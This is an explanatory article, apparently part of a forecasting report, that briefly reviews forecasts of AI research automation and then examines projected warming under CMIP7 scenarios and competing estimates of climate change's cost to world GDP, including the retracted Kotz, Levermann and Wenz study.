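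Firms have to learn to use what researchers invent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models the regular work of Epoch AI's staff, such as planning projects and designing graphics, and the best model averaged 65%. They note that the economic effects of AI have grown more slowly than its test scores. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, agrees that today's models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn, but he expects AI research to advance rapidly anyway.

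Energy would limit an explosion of production sooner than an explosion of software. The IEA estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity and would use just under 3% in 2030. That is a problem for local grids, but it would not stop research. If an economy grew by 20% a year and its energy supply grew by 8%, as renewable output is doing now, it would have to cut energy use per unit of GDP by 10% every year, about six times as fast as the world did in 2025. Growth that fast would have to come mostly from designs, medicines and services until people could build power stations much more quickly.

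### How far apart informed forecasts are

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than about 0.7% over ten years. He used the same cost-share rule that economists apply to energy, multiplying the 4.6% of work that AI could profitably take over by an average cost saving of about 14%. The 4.6% figure now looks much too low, given what AI agents can do. The method also leaves out any effect of AI on invention, and most of the case for rapid growth rests on that effect.

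At the other extreme, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones, even if it could hire the best humans in the world. They moved their forecasts earlier after METR's estimate for Anthropic, so an error in that estimate would matter a good deal. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, having thought earlier in the year that superintelligence was most of a decade away.

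Patel then brought together two people who disagree about how fast AI will improve. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the 2027 date, thinks it more likely than not that AI will become better than any human expert before 2029, through a rapid feedback loop in AI research. Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, puts the chance at around 20% and gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. Patel (2026) describes their main disagreement in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* as whether better software alone, on a fixed supply of chips, can keep speeding up its own improvement. Both thought society's lack of an adequate plan for either case mattered more than the gap between their probabilities.

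## How much warming should a forecast assume?

A forecast of growth and energy use implies a level of carbon dioxide emissions, and so an amount of warming. Estimates from late 2026 suggest that if governments keep their present policies, warming in 2100 will be about 2.4 to 2.9°C above the 1850–1900 average, roughly double the warming so far. The range around those figures matters more than the figures themselves, because the same policies could lead to anywhere from 2.2°C to nearly 4°C.

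### From emissions to temperature

Carbon dioxide warms the planet in four steps.

1. People emit about 40 billion tonnes of it a year by burning fossil fuels, making cement and clearing land.
2. Oceans and plants take up a little over half. The rest stays in the air and raises the concentration by one part per million (ppm) for every 7.8 billion tonnes. The concentration was about 280 ppm before the Industrial Revolution and is about 425 ppm now.
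3. The extra gas absorbs heat that the Earth would otherwise radiate into space, so the planet gains more energy than it loses. Climate scientists call this effect radiative forcing and measure it in watts per square metre.
4. The surface warms until the Earth again loses as much energy as it gains. This takes centuries, because the oceans warm slowly.

Each doubling of the concentration adds about the same forcing. The eventual warming from carbon dioxide is therefore roughly

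$$\Delta T = S\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right),$$

where $C$ is the concentration, $C_0$ is the concentration before industry, and $S$ is the climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from one doubling. Without any feedbacks $S$ would be a little over 1°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, melting ice uncovers darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight, and clouds change. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather uses a median of 3°C and a 90% range of 2.0 to 5.1°C in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026), to match the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on the subject.

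At today's concentration, carbon dioxide alone would eventually cause 1.2°C of warming if the sensitivity is 2°C, 1.8°C if it is 3°C, and 3.1°C if it is 5.1°C. The warming so far does not show which is right, because the oceans are still warming, methane and other gases add to the warming, and particles from burning coal and oil offset some of it by reflecting sunlight. The amount of cooling from these particles is uncertain, so a low sensitivity with little cooling fits the past about as well as a higher one with more cooling.

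Forecasters can estimate warming from carbon dioxide using the total that people have ever emitted, because the two are nearly proportional, at about 0.45°C per trillion tonnes by the IPCC's best estimate. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) accordingly warns that every five years of emissions at the current level add about 0.1°C to peak warming, in a summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

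### Three sources of uncertainty

Policy and technology determine how much people emit. In the newest set of emissions scenarios for climate models, total emissions for 2024–2100 range from 310 billion to about 3,820 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The difference in warming between those extremes is about 1.6°C by the shortcut and 1.7°C in Hausfather's climate model.

Climate sensitivity matters about as much as policy. If present policies continue, Hausfather gets a 90% range of 2.2 to 3.9°C for 2100. A forecaster who knew exactly what every government would do would still face this 1.7°C spread, which is as large as the one between the most and least ambitious policies. The range for 2100 is proportionally narrower than the range for sensitivity because a more sensitive climate takes longer to reach its final temperature.

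The carbon cycle, the exchange of carbon between air, land and sea, could also change. Warmer water holds less carbon dioxide, warmer soils release it faster, and thawing permafrost adds more. If people emitted another 2,800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and 55% of it stayed in the air instead of 45%, the concentration would reach about 620 ppm instead of 590. That would add about a quarter of a degree to the eventual warming at a sensitivity of 3°C. This uncertainty is smaller than the other two, unless the land and oceans absorb much less carbon than this example assumes.

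### The late-2026 estimates

UNEP's annual *Emissions Gap Report* compares countries' policies with their promises. The 2026 edition projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges for 2030 and 2035, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Meeting every net-zero target as well would limit warming to 2.1°C, according to a thread by Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist who contributed to the report (2026). Climate Action Tracker, a research project that rates governments' climate policies, gives its own figures in *Without rapid climate action, the world is heading to irrecoverable overshoot* (2026).

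| Source | What governments do | Warming in 2100 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNEP | Keep current policies | 2.8°C | 10% chance of more than 3.4°C |
| UNEP | Meet their 2030 and 2035 pledges | 2.6°C | |
| UNEP | Meet all pledges and net-zero targets | 2.1°C | |
| Climate Action Tracker | Keep current policies | 2.7°C | 2.2–3.4°C |
| Climate Action Tracker | Meet their 2030 and 2035 targets | 2.6°C | 2.1–3.2°C |
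| Climate Action Tracker | Also meet binding long-term targets | 2.1°C | 1.7–2.6°C |
| Climate Action Tracker | Meet every announced target | 1.9°C | 1.5–2.4°C |
| Hausfather | Keep the policies of 2025 | 2.9°C | 2.2–3.9°C |

The IEA's latest *World Energy Outlook* has warming of at least 2.4°C unless governments go beyond the policies they have adopted or firmly planned.

These headline figures are based on different probabilities. UNEP's 2.8°C is the level that warming has a 66% chance of staying below, as the journalist Martin Jendrischik points out in *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026), so there is about a one in three chance of more. The other sources give a middle estimate, with warming about equally likely to be higher or lower. If the probabilities roughly follow a bell curve, the warming levels UNEP gives for 66% and 90% probability imply a middle estimate of about 2.5°C, which would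 make UNEP more optimistic about current policies than Climate Action Tracker, despite its higher headline figure. The choice of probability may also explain why another UN report, in September, gave 2.6°C for current policies, according to Borenstein's *World to surpass 1.5-degree climate goal ‘in the next few years’* (2026).

Projected warming has fallen since countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, when the outlook was 3 to 3.5°C, according to the Dutch environmental agency PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025). UNEP's estimate for current policies fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, though 0.1°C of the drop came from changes in method, and it has not changed since. Climate Action Tracker finds that progress has essentially stalled for five years. Projected warming under pledges rose over the past year from 2.3–2.5°C to 2.6°C, which Rogelj attributes mainly to the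 reversal of climate policies in the United States.

Warming of 1.5°C, the Paris Agreement's more ambitious limit, is no longer a reasonable central forecast. Climate Action Tracker expects long-term warming to pass it around 2030. On the lowest path that UNEP still thinks possible, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That path would require greenhouse gas emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, or 5.7% a year, while the latest pledges would cut them by 11% to 15%. It would also require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, equal to eight years of current emissions. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

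### Why the old top scenario went

Climate modelling groups around the world run the same few scenarios so that they can compare results, and the IPCC relies on those runs in its assessments. The set for its last assessment combined two things. One was a storyline about society, called a Shared Socioeconomic Pathway (SSP). There are five:

- SSP1, in which countries pursue sustainability
- SSP2, in which current trends broadly continue
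- SSP3, in which rival regions cooperate little
- SSP4, in which inequality deepens
- SSP5, in which fossil fuels drive rapid development

Each scenario also had a level of forcing for 2100. SSP5-8.5, the highest scenario, paired the fifth storyline with a forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre. In it, people burn enormous amounts of coal and emit about 126 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2100, three times as much as now.

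Detlef van Vuuren, Brian O'Neill and colleagues designed the replacement set of scenarios for the next IPCC assessment. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026), they judge emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 implausible because renewable energy has become much cheaper, many countries now have climate policies, and recent emissions have not followed such a path. They call a scenario plausible if it has a non-negligible chance of happening, and acknowledge that this judgement is subjective. They also raised the bottom of the range, because emissions did not start to fall in 2020 as the lowest old scenarios required.

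Hausfather ran the final versions through a simple climate model with 841 different settings, chosen to match past warming and the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity. The table gives the results, with SSP5-8.5 for comparison.

| Scenario | What happens | Carbon dioxide, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (retired) | Coal-heavy growth | 7,600 | 4.6°C (3.5–6.2) |
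| High | Countries undo climate policies | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-low | As high, then net zero by 2100 | 2,566 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies stay as in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-low | As medium until 2040, then net zero by 2100 | 1,757 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Warming likely stays below 2°C | 673 | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-negative | A larger overshoot of 1.5°C, then large removals | 384 | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
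| Very low | As little overshoot of 1.5°C as plausible | 310 | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

In some accounts, warming in the new set tops out at about 3.3°C, while in others the high scenario could exceed 4°C. Both are correct, because the lower figure is a central estimate. Van Vuuren and colleagues expected central estimates across the set to range from 1.5 to almost 3.5°C. For the high scenario, the figures in the table imply roughly a 15% chance of passing 4°C by 2100, and Hausfather puts the chance at about 60% by 2150.

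The results may change once the full climate models have run the scenarios. Earlier rounds gave every model the same carbon dioxide concentrations, which hid the uncertainty in the carbon cycle. In the new round, models that can calculate concentrations from emissions will do so, and Van Vuuren and colleagues expect this may widen the range. Hausfather's simple model also gives 0.1 to 0.3°C less warming late in the century than the IPCC assessed for the highest of the old scenarios.

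The updated storylines also change population and income. SSP2 now has 9.9 billion people in 2100, a billion more than in the original, and income per person is 10% to 25% lower than before in most storylines. These income figures don't include any damage from climate change.

### Progress or a corrected mistake?

Critics such as the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. think the change confirms that years of research on the effects of warming rest on an unrealistic scenario. They have a point, because researchers criticised the coal assumptions in the top scenario as early as 2017, yet many studies went on presenting it as "business as usual", meaning what to expect if governments did nothing. In 2020 Hausfather and the climate researcher Glen Peters criticised this practice in *Nature*.

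How much this weakens a study depends on how it reports its results. An estimate of crop losses "by 2100" under SSP5-8.5 describes a world 4.6°C warmer, so it is a poor forecast. But if the study also gives the losses at 2°C and 3°C, a forecaster can still use those figures, because the simulated world passes through both temperatures as it warms. Some error remains, since the simulated world reaches 3°C sooner than the real one probably would, which leaves farmers less time to adapt and ice sheets less time to melt.

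Others credit the change to policy and cheap clean energy. Warming under current policies is projected to be about 1.7°C lower than under SSP5-8.5, and Hausfather attributes around 0.7°C of that difference to real progress. The remaining 1.0°C arises because SSP5-8.5 was always closer to a worst case than to a likely outcome. Hausfather, Peters and the climate scientist Piers Forster therefore warn against overstating the progress. The 0.7°C is uncertain because it depends on a guess about how much people would have emitted without climate policies or cheap solar panels.

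The critics are right to fault studies that treated the top scenario as a forecast, but that scenario's retirement does not mean that scientists now expect much less warming than they did a few years ago. The medium scenario resembles SSP2-4.5 from the previous set.

### A distribution to carry forward

Projections under current policies estimate what would happen if policies stayed the same, but a forecaster also has to estimate how likely that is. Van Vuuren and colleagues decline to assign probabilities to their scenarios, because doing so requires judgements on which researchers disagree, and they say the future might fall outside the set. Hausfather thinks policies will probably keep getting stronger, as they have for two decades, but they could also weaken, as they did in the United States under Donald Trump.

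A single forecast still requires weights for the scenarios, such as 40% for medium, 35% for medium-to-low, 15% for low and 10% for high. The very low scenario gets nothing because it needs rapid cuts to begin almost immediately, and global emissions are roughly flat. The low-to-negative scenario allows a later start, but it also gets nothing because people would have to remove about 2,360 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air by 2150. Hausfather equates that to roughly 60 years of today's emissions, and many of the removal methods are still at an early stage. The high scenario gets little because countries would have to undo existing policies and the growth of renewables would have to slow substantially. The chances in the table come from fitting a simple curve to each of Hausfather's ranges.

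| Scenario | Weight | Chance of more than 2°C in 2100 | More than 3°C | More than 4°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | over 99% | 76% | 15% |
| Medium | 40% | 98% | 44% | 3% |
| Medium-to-low | 35% | 79% | 13% | under 1% |
| Low | 15% | 36% | 1% | close to 0 |
| All four combined | 100% | 82% | 30% | 3% |

The combined distribution has a middle estimate of 2.6°C and a 90% range of about 1.6 to 3.8°C. Raising the weight on the high scenario to 25%, with 45% on medium, 30% on medium-to-low and none on low, would give about a 42% chance of warming above 3°C and a 5% chance of warming above 4°C. With 5% on high, 25% on medium, 40% on medium-to-low and 30% on low, the chances would be 20% and 2%. All these weights are reasonable, so a forecast should show how much its conclusions depend on them. Adding a little to the chance of warming above 4°C seems sensible, because the simple model leaves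 out abrupt changes such as a rapid dieback of the Amazon forest.

No single scenario can replace this distribution. Used alone, the low scenario would make 3°C look almost impossible, and the high one would make it look likely. Even the medium scenario would leave out any change in policy over the next 75 years. If harm rises faster than temperature, the upper part of the range also matters out of proportion to its probability.

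Most published figures stop at 2100, but warming would continue after that if the policies of 2025 stayed in place. It would pass 3°C around 2110, and the chance of more than 4°C would rise from 3% in 2100 to about 25% in 2150 and eventually to around 50%.

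## How much poorer would warming make the world?

Published estimates of the cost of another degree of warming range from a little over 1% to more than 20% of world GDP. The estimates mostly rely on similar records of income and temperature, but economists disagree about whether a hotter climate lowers income once or keeps slowing its growth, and about whether to study each country's temperature or global temperature. The losses are all measured against what income would have been in the same year without the warming, so a 10% loss in 2100 does not mean people will be 10% poorer than they are now.

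### How heat costs money

Heat slows outdoor workers, shrinks harvests and wears out roads, and dry summers leave power stations short of cooling water. Science Media Center Germany's *Was kostet der Klimawandel?* (2026) explains that other losses reach people through prices, for example when low water on the Rhine delays barges or when insurers raise their premiums. Warming also brings gains, such as lower heating bills, fewer deaths from cold and, in good conditions, better harvests of crops that grow faster in air with more carbon dioxide. Some losses are also offset by gains elsewhere, so if tourists choose Denmark over Spain, Spain's loss may be large even though the world loses very little.

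Adding up disaster losses does not give the cost of climate change. Extreme weather caused direct losses of about €822 billion in the European Union between 1980 and 2024, a quarter of them in the last four years of that period, according to Auffhammer, Schwarze and Seneviratne (2026), in *Die Kosten des Klimawandels*. The recent rate is about €50 billion a year, or 0.3% of the EU's GDP. But some of those floods and storms would have happened without climate change, and losses also rise because there are more buildings to destroy. The total also leaves out gradual losses, such as work not done on hot days. Economists therefore have to estimate what income would have been without warming.

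### Adding up losses sector by sector

The older method works from the parts of the economy upwards. Researchers estimate how warming changes farm yields, energy bills, coastal flooding and so on, put a price on each change, and add them up. William Nordhaus, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, built this approach into a model called DICE around 1990. A damage function in the model turns each level of warming into a share of GDP lost. In the latest version, by Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, it amounts to

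$$\Omega(T) = 0.031\left(\frac{T}{3}\right)^2,$$

where $T$ is warming in °C since 1765 and $\Omega$ is the share lost. The loss is 3.1% at 3°C and 7.0% at 4.5°C. At 2.6°C, the middle estimate for 2100 from the distribution above, it would be 2.3%. One more degree on top of today's 1.4°C or so would cost about 1.3%.

The 3.1% has three parts. Surveys of published damage studies give 1.6%. A study of tipping points, which are abrupt and hard-to-reverse changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet, adds 1%. Barrage and Nordhaus add the last 0.5% based on their own judgement, to allow for harms that nobody has measured reliably. The total is nearly twice that in the 2016 version.

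The method makes each assumption easy to see, but a loss that nobody has studied counts as zero unless the modellers add a guess. Barrage and Nordhaus say that most of the studies they surveyed omit extreme events, social unrest and the loss of species. They also warn against using the formula above 4°C, where evidence is very limited. Pricing sectors one at a time can also mislead, for the same reason that energy's cost share can. Farming is only about 4% of world GDP, so losing a quarter of all harvests would be counted as a 1% loss. The real loss would be larger, because food is hard to replace and its price would rise steeply in a shortage that large.

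### Learning from past weather

The other method works from GDP itself. Temperatures vary from year to year for reasons that have nothing to do with the economy, so an economist can check whether countries grow more slowly in their hot years. Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel did this in *Nature* in 2015 with data on 166 countries from 1960 to 2010. In simplified form their equation is

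$$g_{it} = a_i + m_t + \beta_1 T_{it} + \beta_2 T_{it}^2 + \text{controls}.$$

Here $g_{it}$ is the growth of GDP per head in country $i$ in year $t$, and $T_{it}$ is its average temperature that year. The term $a_i$ captures permanent differences between countries, and $m_t$ captures anything that affects all countries in the same year, such as a world recession. With the squared term, a warmer year can raise growth in cold countries and lower it in hot ones.

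"Global Non-linear Effect of Temperature on Economic Production" (2015) found that economic growth was highest at an average temperature of about 13°C, roughly the climate of northern California. It then applied this relationship between temperature and growth to a scenario with very high emissions, the forerunner of the now retired SSP5-8.5, and concluded that income per head in 2100 would be 23% lower than without warming. That was around ten times the loss that users of the DICE model expected at the time. Most of the difference came from the paper's assumption that a country that stays 1°C hotter loses the same amount of growth every year.

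### One loss, or a loss every year?

A small model by Nath, Ramey and Klenow (2025), in *How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?*, shows why that assumption matters. Each country's technology depends partly on its own past technology and partly on what it borrows from the leading countries. Let $\omega$ be the weight on borrowing, between 0 and 1. If hotter weather makes a country 1% less efficient at adopting and inventing technology each year, and the leading countries are unaffected, its income after $n$ years is lower by about

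$$1\% \times \frac{1-(1-\omega)^n}{\omega}.$$

The table works this out for three values of $\omega$, with compounding.

| Years after the climate warms | Level effect ($\omega = 1$) | Slow catch-up ($\omega = 0.2$) | Growth effect ($\omega = 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| 25 | 1% | 4.9% | 22% |
| 75 | 1% | 4.9% | 53% |

When $\omega$ is 1, the country takes all its technology from abroad, so it stays 1% behind and grows as fast as everyone else. When $\omega$ is 0, it relies only on its own technology, and each year's loss adds to the last. If the country borrows any technology, the gap eventually stops widening, but it ends up much larger if the country borrows a little than if it borrows a lot. An economist could not distinguish these cases using only the first year's data.

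Nath and colleagues argue that countries do borrow technology from one another. Technologically leading countries have grown at similar rates whether or not they file many patents. Gaps in income between countries last for generations, but gaps in growth rates usually close. If warming had a lasting effect on growth rates, the results for individual regions would also be implausible. By 2099, it would make sub-Saharan Africa 88% poorer than it would otherwise be and nearly double Europe's income.

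To see how long the damage lasts, they followed GDP for ten years after unexpectedly warm years, using data for 1960 to 2019. In a country with an average temperature of 25°C, an extra 1°C lowered GDP by about 1% in the same year, and five years later the loss was slightly larger. Cold countries gained, but by less. The losses lasted partly because the heat lingered, with about 40% of a temperature shock remaining the next year and 20% after five years. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States*, a 2025 comparison of recent studies, also stresses that heat lingers, because researchers who ignore this may blame one hot year for damage done by several.

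Nath and colleagues allow for this by dividing the total GDP lost over the ten years by the total extra heat. Suppose, in round numbers, that GDP stays 1% lower for all ten years, while temperature is 1°C higher in the first year and averages 0.25°C higher over the other nine. The country then loses 10% of a year's GDP to 3.25 degree-years of heat, or about 3% for each degree of lasting warming.

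The estimated global loss is 2.2% to 3.5% of GDP per degree of warming. The headline figure of 8% to 13% in 2099 assumes 3.7°C of warming, which is near the top of the range that late-2026 projections support. At the same rates, a further 1.2°C from now, which would take the world to about 2.6°C, would reduce GDP by roughly 3% to 4%.

This is the most careful of the estimates based on local weather, but like the others it has to extrapolate. By 2099 the hottest countries will be hotter than any country in the data, so their projected losses, which make up much of the total harm, are the least certain part of the result. The estimate also excludes hurricanes, coastal flooding and tipping points.

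### Local heat and global heat

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig 2024; revised version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026) objects to the term $m_t$ because comparing countries within a year can only reveal damage that differs between them. Suppose that a warm year for the planet brings droughts and storms that lower GDP by 2% everywhere, and that countries that are themselves unusually hot that year lose another 0.1%. Because all countries share the 2% loss, $m_t$ absorbs it, and the economist reports a loss of 0.1%.

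They therefore measured how world GDP per head responds when the global average temperature, oceans included, rises above its trend. They used data on 173 countries from 1960 to 2019, and separately on 43 countries from 1860 to 2019. After a 1°C rise, GDP per head fell for several years. It was down 14% after six years in the broader data (95% confidence interval 6% to 22%) and 18% after five years in the longer data. Because the extra warmth partly fades, they estimate that a lasting 1°C rise would cause larger losses, of 22% and 34% respectively. When they ran the same calculation on each country's own temperature, they got about 3%, close to the result of Nath and colleagues.

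Their figure has grown with revisions. The first version gave 12% for each degree, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). The January 2026 version puts the loss in 2100 at 53%, with a range of 29% to 77%, if the world warms by 2°C from 2024 to 2100. *The Global Versus Local Identification of Macroeconomic Damages* (Owen and Schneider, 2026) gives 45% for the same warming, which would leave the world 3°C above pre-industrial levels.

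There is a physical reason to expect global temperature to matter more than a country's own temperature, because heavy rain and drought in one country depend on the temperature of distant oceans and the moisture that winds carry from them. Bilal and Känzig found that extreme heat, drought, wind and rain all became much more common after years when the planet was warm, but only slightly more common after years when a single country was warm. These extremes account for about half of the economic effect they estimate. They doubt that damage spreading through trade explains the other half, and its cause has not been identified.

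The method relies on very few observations. There is one global average temperature a year, and the years since 1960 include only a dozen or so strong warm spells. Several of these came close to economic crises that had other causes. The El Niño of 1972–73, a periodic warming of the Pacific, ended just before the first oil crisis, and the one of 1997–98 overlapped with the Asian financial crisis. Bilal and Känzig report that their result holds when they control for recessions, interest rates and commodity prices, and when they exclude El Niño and volcanic eruptions. It also appears in data from before 1929. These checks make coincidence less likely, but the sample is still small.

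Global temperature also rarely strays more than 0.3°C from its trend, so an estimate for 1°C requires scaling up the observed effect several times. A sudden warm year may do more harm per degree than warming spread over decades, because people have no time to prepare.

The hardest result to accept is Bilal and Känzig's estimate that world GDP per head would now be more than 20% higher if the planet had not warmed since 1960, and that by 2019 warming was cutting annual growth by a third. They say nobody noticed because the loss built up slowly and was hidden by much larger economic fluctuations. That is possible, but it would mean that warming has already cost about as much as a long depression and that economists could not detect the loss by other methods.

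Owen and Schneider object instead that a single global figure cannot show where the damage occurs or through which industries. They work at the EDHEC Climate Institute, which is part of a French business school and sells regional estimates based on local weather, so they have a stake in that method. Even so, a government planning flood defences would need the regional detail.

### The study that *Nature* retracted

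The best-known estimate of recent years came from Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. They reported in *Nature* in April 2024 that warming would cut average world income by 19% by 2049, with a likely range of 11% to 29%, regardless of later emissions. They put the damage at $38 trillion a year by then, and estimated a 62% loss of income by 2100 if emissions were very high. They used data for more than 1,600 regions instead of whole countries, counted rainfall and daily swings in temperature as well as averages, and allowed the effects of a shock to build up for as long as ten years.

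Within months, the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and supervisors, adopted the new damage function for its climate scenarios, which banks use to test their own resilience. It did so partly because the function covers more kinds of weather and includes lasting effects (NGFS, 2024). The scenarios' projected losses for 2050 rose to about 15% of world GDP, three times the earlier estimate, according to Carbon Tracker's *NGFS scenarios and the damage done*.

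In one of two critiques *Nature* published in August 2025, Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Hsiang, who co-wrote the 2015 study, found that leaving out Uzbekistan cut the projected loss in 2100 from 62% to 23%. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the fault to Uzbekistan's figures for 1995 to 1999, which had been converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices. This created a huge false jump in output in 2000, when the data switched to a different source.

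Christof Schötz, who also works at PIK, criticised the statistics. Neighbouring regions tend to boom and slump together, so 1,600 regions provide far less independent information than 1,600 separate countries would. Treating the regions as independent had made the range of likely results too narrow.

Kotz and his co-authors corrected the data, changed their controls and allowed for links between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. The central estimate for mid-century fell only from 19% to 17%, but the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) reports that *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and that the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the new version still ignored strong links between distant regions in the same economic zone. Another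 critic, cited in EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* (2026), thinks that adding up ten years of delayed effects exaggerates the damage.

The authors said they would resubmit the paper, but no peer-reviewed replacement seems to have appeared by early December 2026. NGFS (2025) left its scenarios online with a warning and promised a new method in the next set, due at the end of 2026. The error shows how much one faulty series can move a world total, but it is little evidence on whether warming does harm, since the estimate without Uzbekistan was in line with the 2015 estimate. More recent work on regional data, *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages* (Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, posted in November 2026), finds that earlier projections missed some damage because they spread the warming evenly over the seasons. Correcting this lowers projected growth by another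 0.05 percentage points a year by mid-century, which would add up to a loss of about 1.3% over 25 years.

### Can the historical record settle the dispute?

In *When Forecasts Meet Reality* (2026), Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues, economists at the IMF and elsewhere, tried to test the rival formulas on recent history. They start with the IMF's five-year growth forecasts, which take no account of unusual weather. They then add the damage each formula implies for the weather that occurred between 2011 and 2019, and check whether this brings the forecasts closer to actual growth.

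The best formulas cut the average error slightly, by up to 6%, but part of that improvement is suspect because the IMF's forecasts are usually too optimistic. Any formula that subtracts something from every country will improve them, whether or not the climate was to blame. The failures are more informative, since the most severe formulas implied that several countries' economies should have shrunk when they did not. Using a weighted average of the formulas that did best, Emmerling and colleagues estimate that warming since 2010 had made Europe's GDP about 1% smaller by 2023. They add that a formula that does badly over a few years could still be right about the end of the century.

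They also explain why the estimates differ so much. Nobody can observe a world without warming. Weather explains only a small part of the variation in growth, so formulas with very different implications fit the record about equally well. A country's growth may also follow its own trend that happens to match the trend in its temperature.

The effect of warming on growth is hard to detect because it is small compared with the usual variation in growth rates. The planet is warming by about 0.02°C a year, so if each degree costs 3% of GDP, warming takes 0.06 percentage points off annual growth. In the data that Emmerling and colleagues use, growth rates typically differ from the average by 5.6 points, nearly a hundred times as much. Even if each degree cost 22% of GDP, warming would take only about 0.4 points off annual growth.

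Schötz, Hassel and Otto (2026), in *Statistical learning for climate-GDP panels*, tested more than 700 weather variables on 203 countries by fitting equations to some of the data and predicting the rest. Average temperature, the variable in most of the studies above, had no predictive power. The best predictor, the previous year's peak humidity, helped only slightly. They also found more faulty data, including a version of a widely used dataset in which output per head in Madrid fell by almost 90% in one year.

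Curtin and Burgess (2026), in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, go further and argue that no equation can recover the relationship from such records. It varies between places and changes as countries get richer and adapt, so economists have to assume most of that variation away. Curtin and Burgess re-ran several leading studies and found the results fragile. Pielke, in *Cargo Cult Climate Economics*, illustrates the variation by saying that El Salvador is not Iraq, and India in 1970 is not India in 2020. He concludes that linking a climate index to GDP cannot give meaningful results. Curtin and Burgess are more careful, and say they do not deny that carbon emissions do harm. An effect of 3% per degree could be real and still be too small to detect in these data.

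| Estimate | Method | Warming assumed | Loss of world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrage and Nordhaus | Sector losses added up | 3°C above the level of 1765 | 3.1% |
| Burke, Hsiang and Miguel | Local temperature, lasting effect on growth | Very high emissions, by 2100 | 23% |
| Nath and colleagues | Local temperature, effect that levels off | 3.7°C, by 2099 | 8–13% |
| Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (retracted, revised figures) | Local weather, effects for up to ten years | Any emissions path, by 2049 | 17% (6–31%) |
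| Bilal and Känzig | Global temperature | 2°C above 2024, by 2100 | 53% (29–77%) |

Averaging the last column would be a mistake because the rows describe different amounts of warming and some share the same data. The Regulatory Review's *Economists Still Agree on Climate Change* (2026) sensibly recommends pooling estimates instead of relying on any single study, because each method leaves out something that another includes. Within the pool, a loss of 2% to 4% of GDP per further degree has the best support. It fits the evidence that countries share technology, and it does not imply large past losses that nobody saw. It is more likely to be too low than too high because it excludes harm that all countries suffer together, so the estimate from global temperature deserves some weight, but much less than a central forecast.

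### Would people adapt?

Estimates from past weather rely on unexpected changes in weather, while climate change is gradual and partly predictable. People who expect hotter summers can install air conditioning, plant other crops or move. In the United States, deaths caused by a very hot day fell by about 75% during the twentieth century, and Alan Barreca and co-authors (2016) attribute almost all of the decline after 1960 to air conditioning. If the poorest countries get richer and adapt in similar ways, estimates based on past heat will exaggerate their losses.

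The evidence from American farming is less encouraging. Burke and Kyle Emerick compared counties that had warmed a lot since 1980 with counties that had not, and reported in 2016 that farmers had offset less than half of the harm that extreme heat does to maize, and perhaps none of it. Some responses also can't be sustained for decades. Farmers can pump groundwater through a drought, but their wells may run dry if every year is that dry.

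Adaptation also costs money. Some costs, such as electricity for cooling, recur for as long as the climate stays hot, while others, such as moving a port, come only once. Science Media Center Germany notes that adaptation is cheaper if warming is slow, because owners can wait to replace buildings and equipment until they wear out.

### What GDP leaves out

GDP leaves out several of the worst effects of warming. An elderly person's death in a heatwave usually doesn't lower GDP, and rebuilding a flooded town can raise it.

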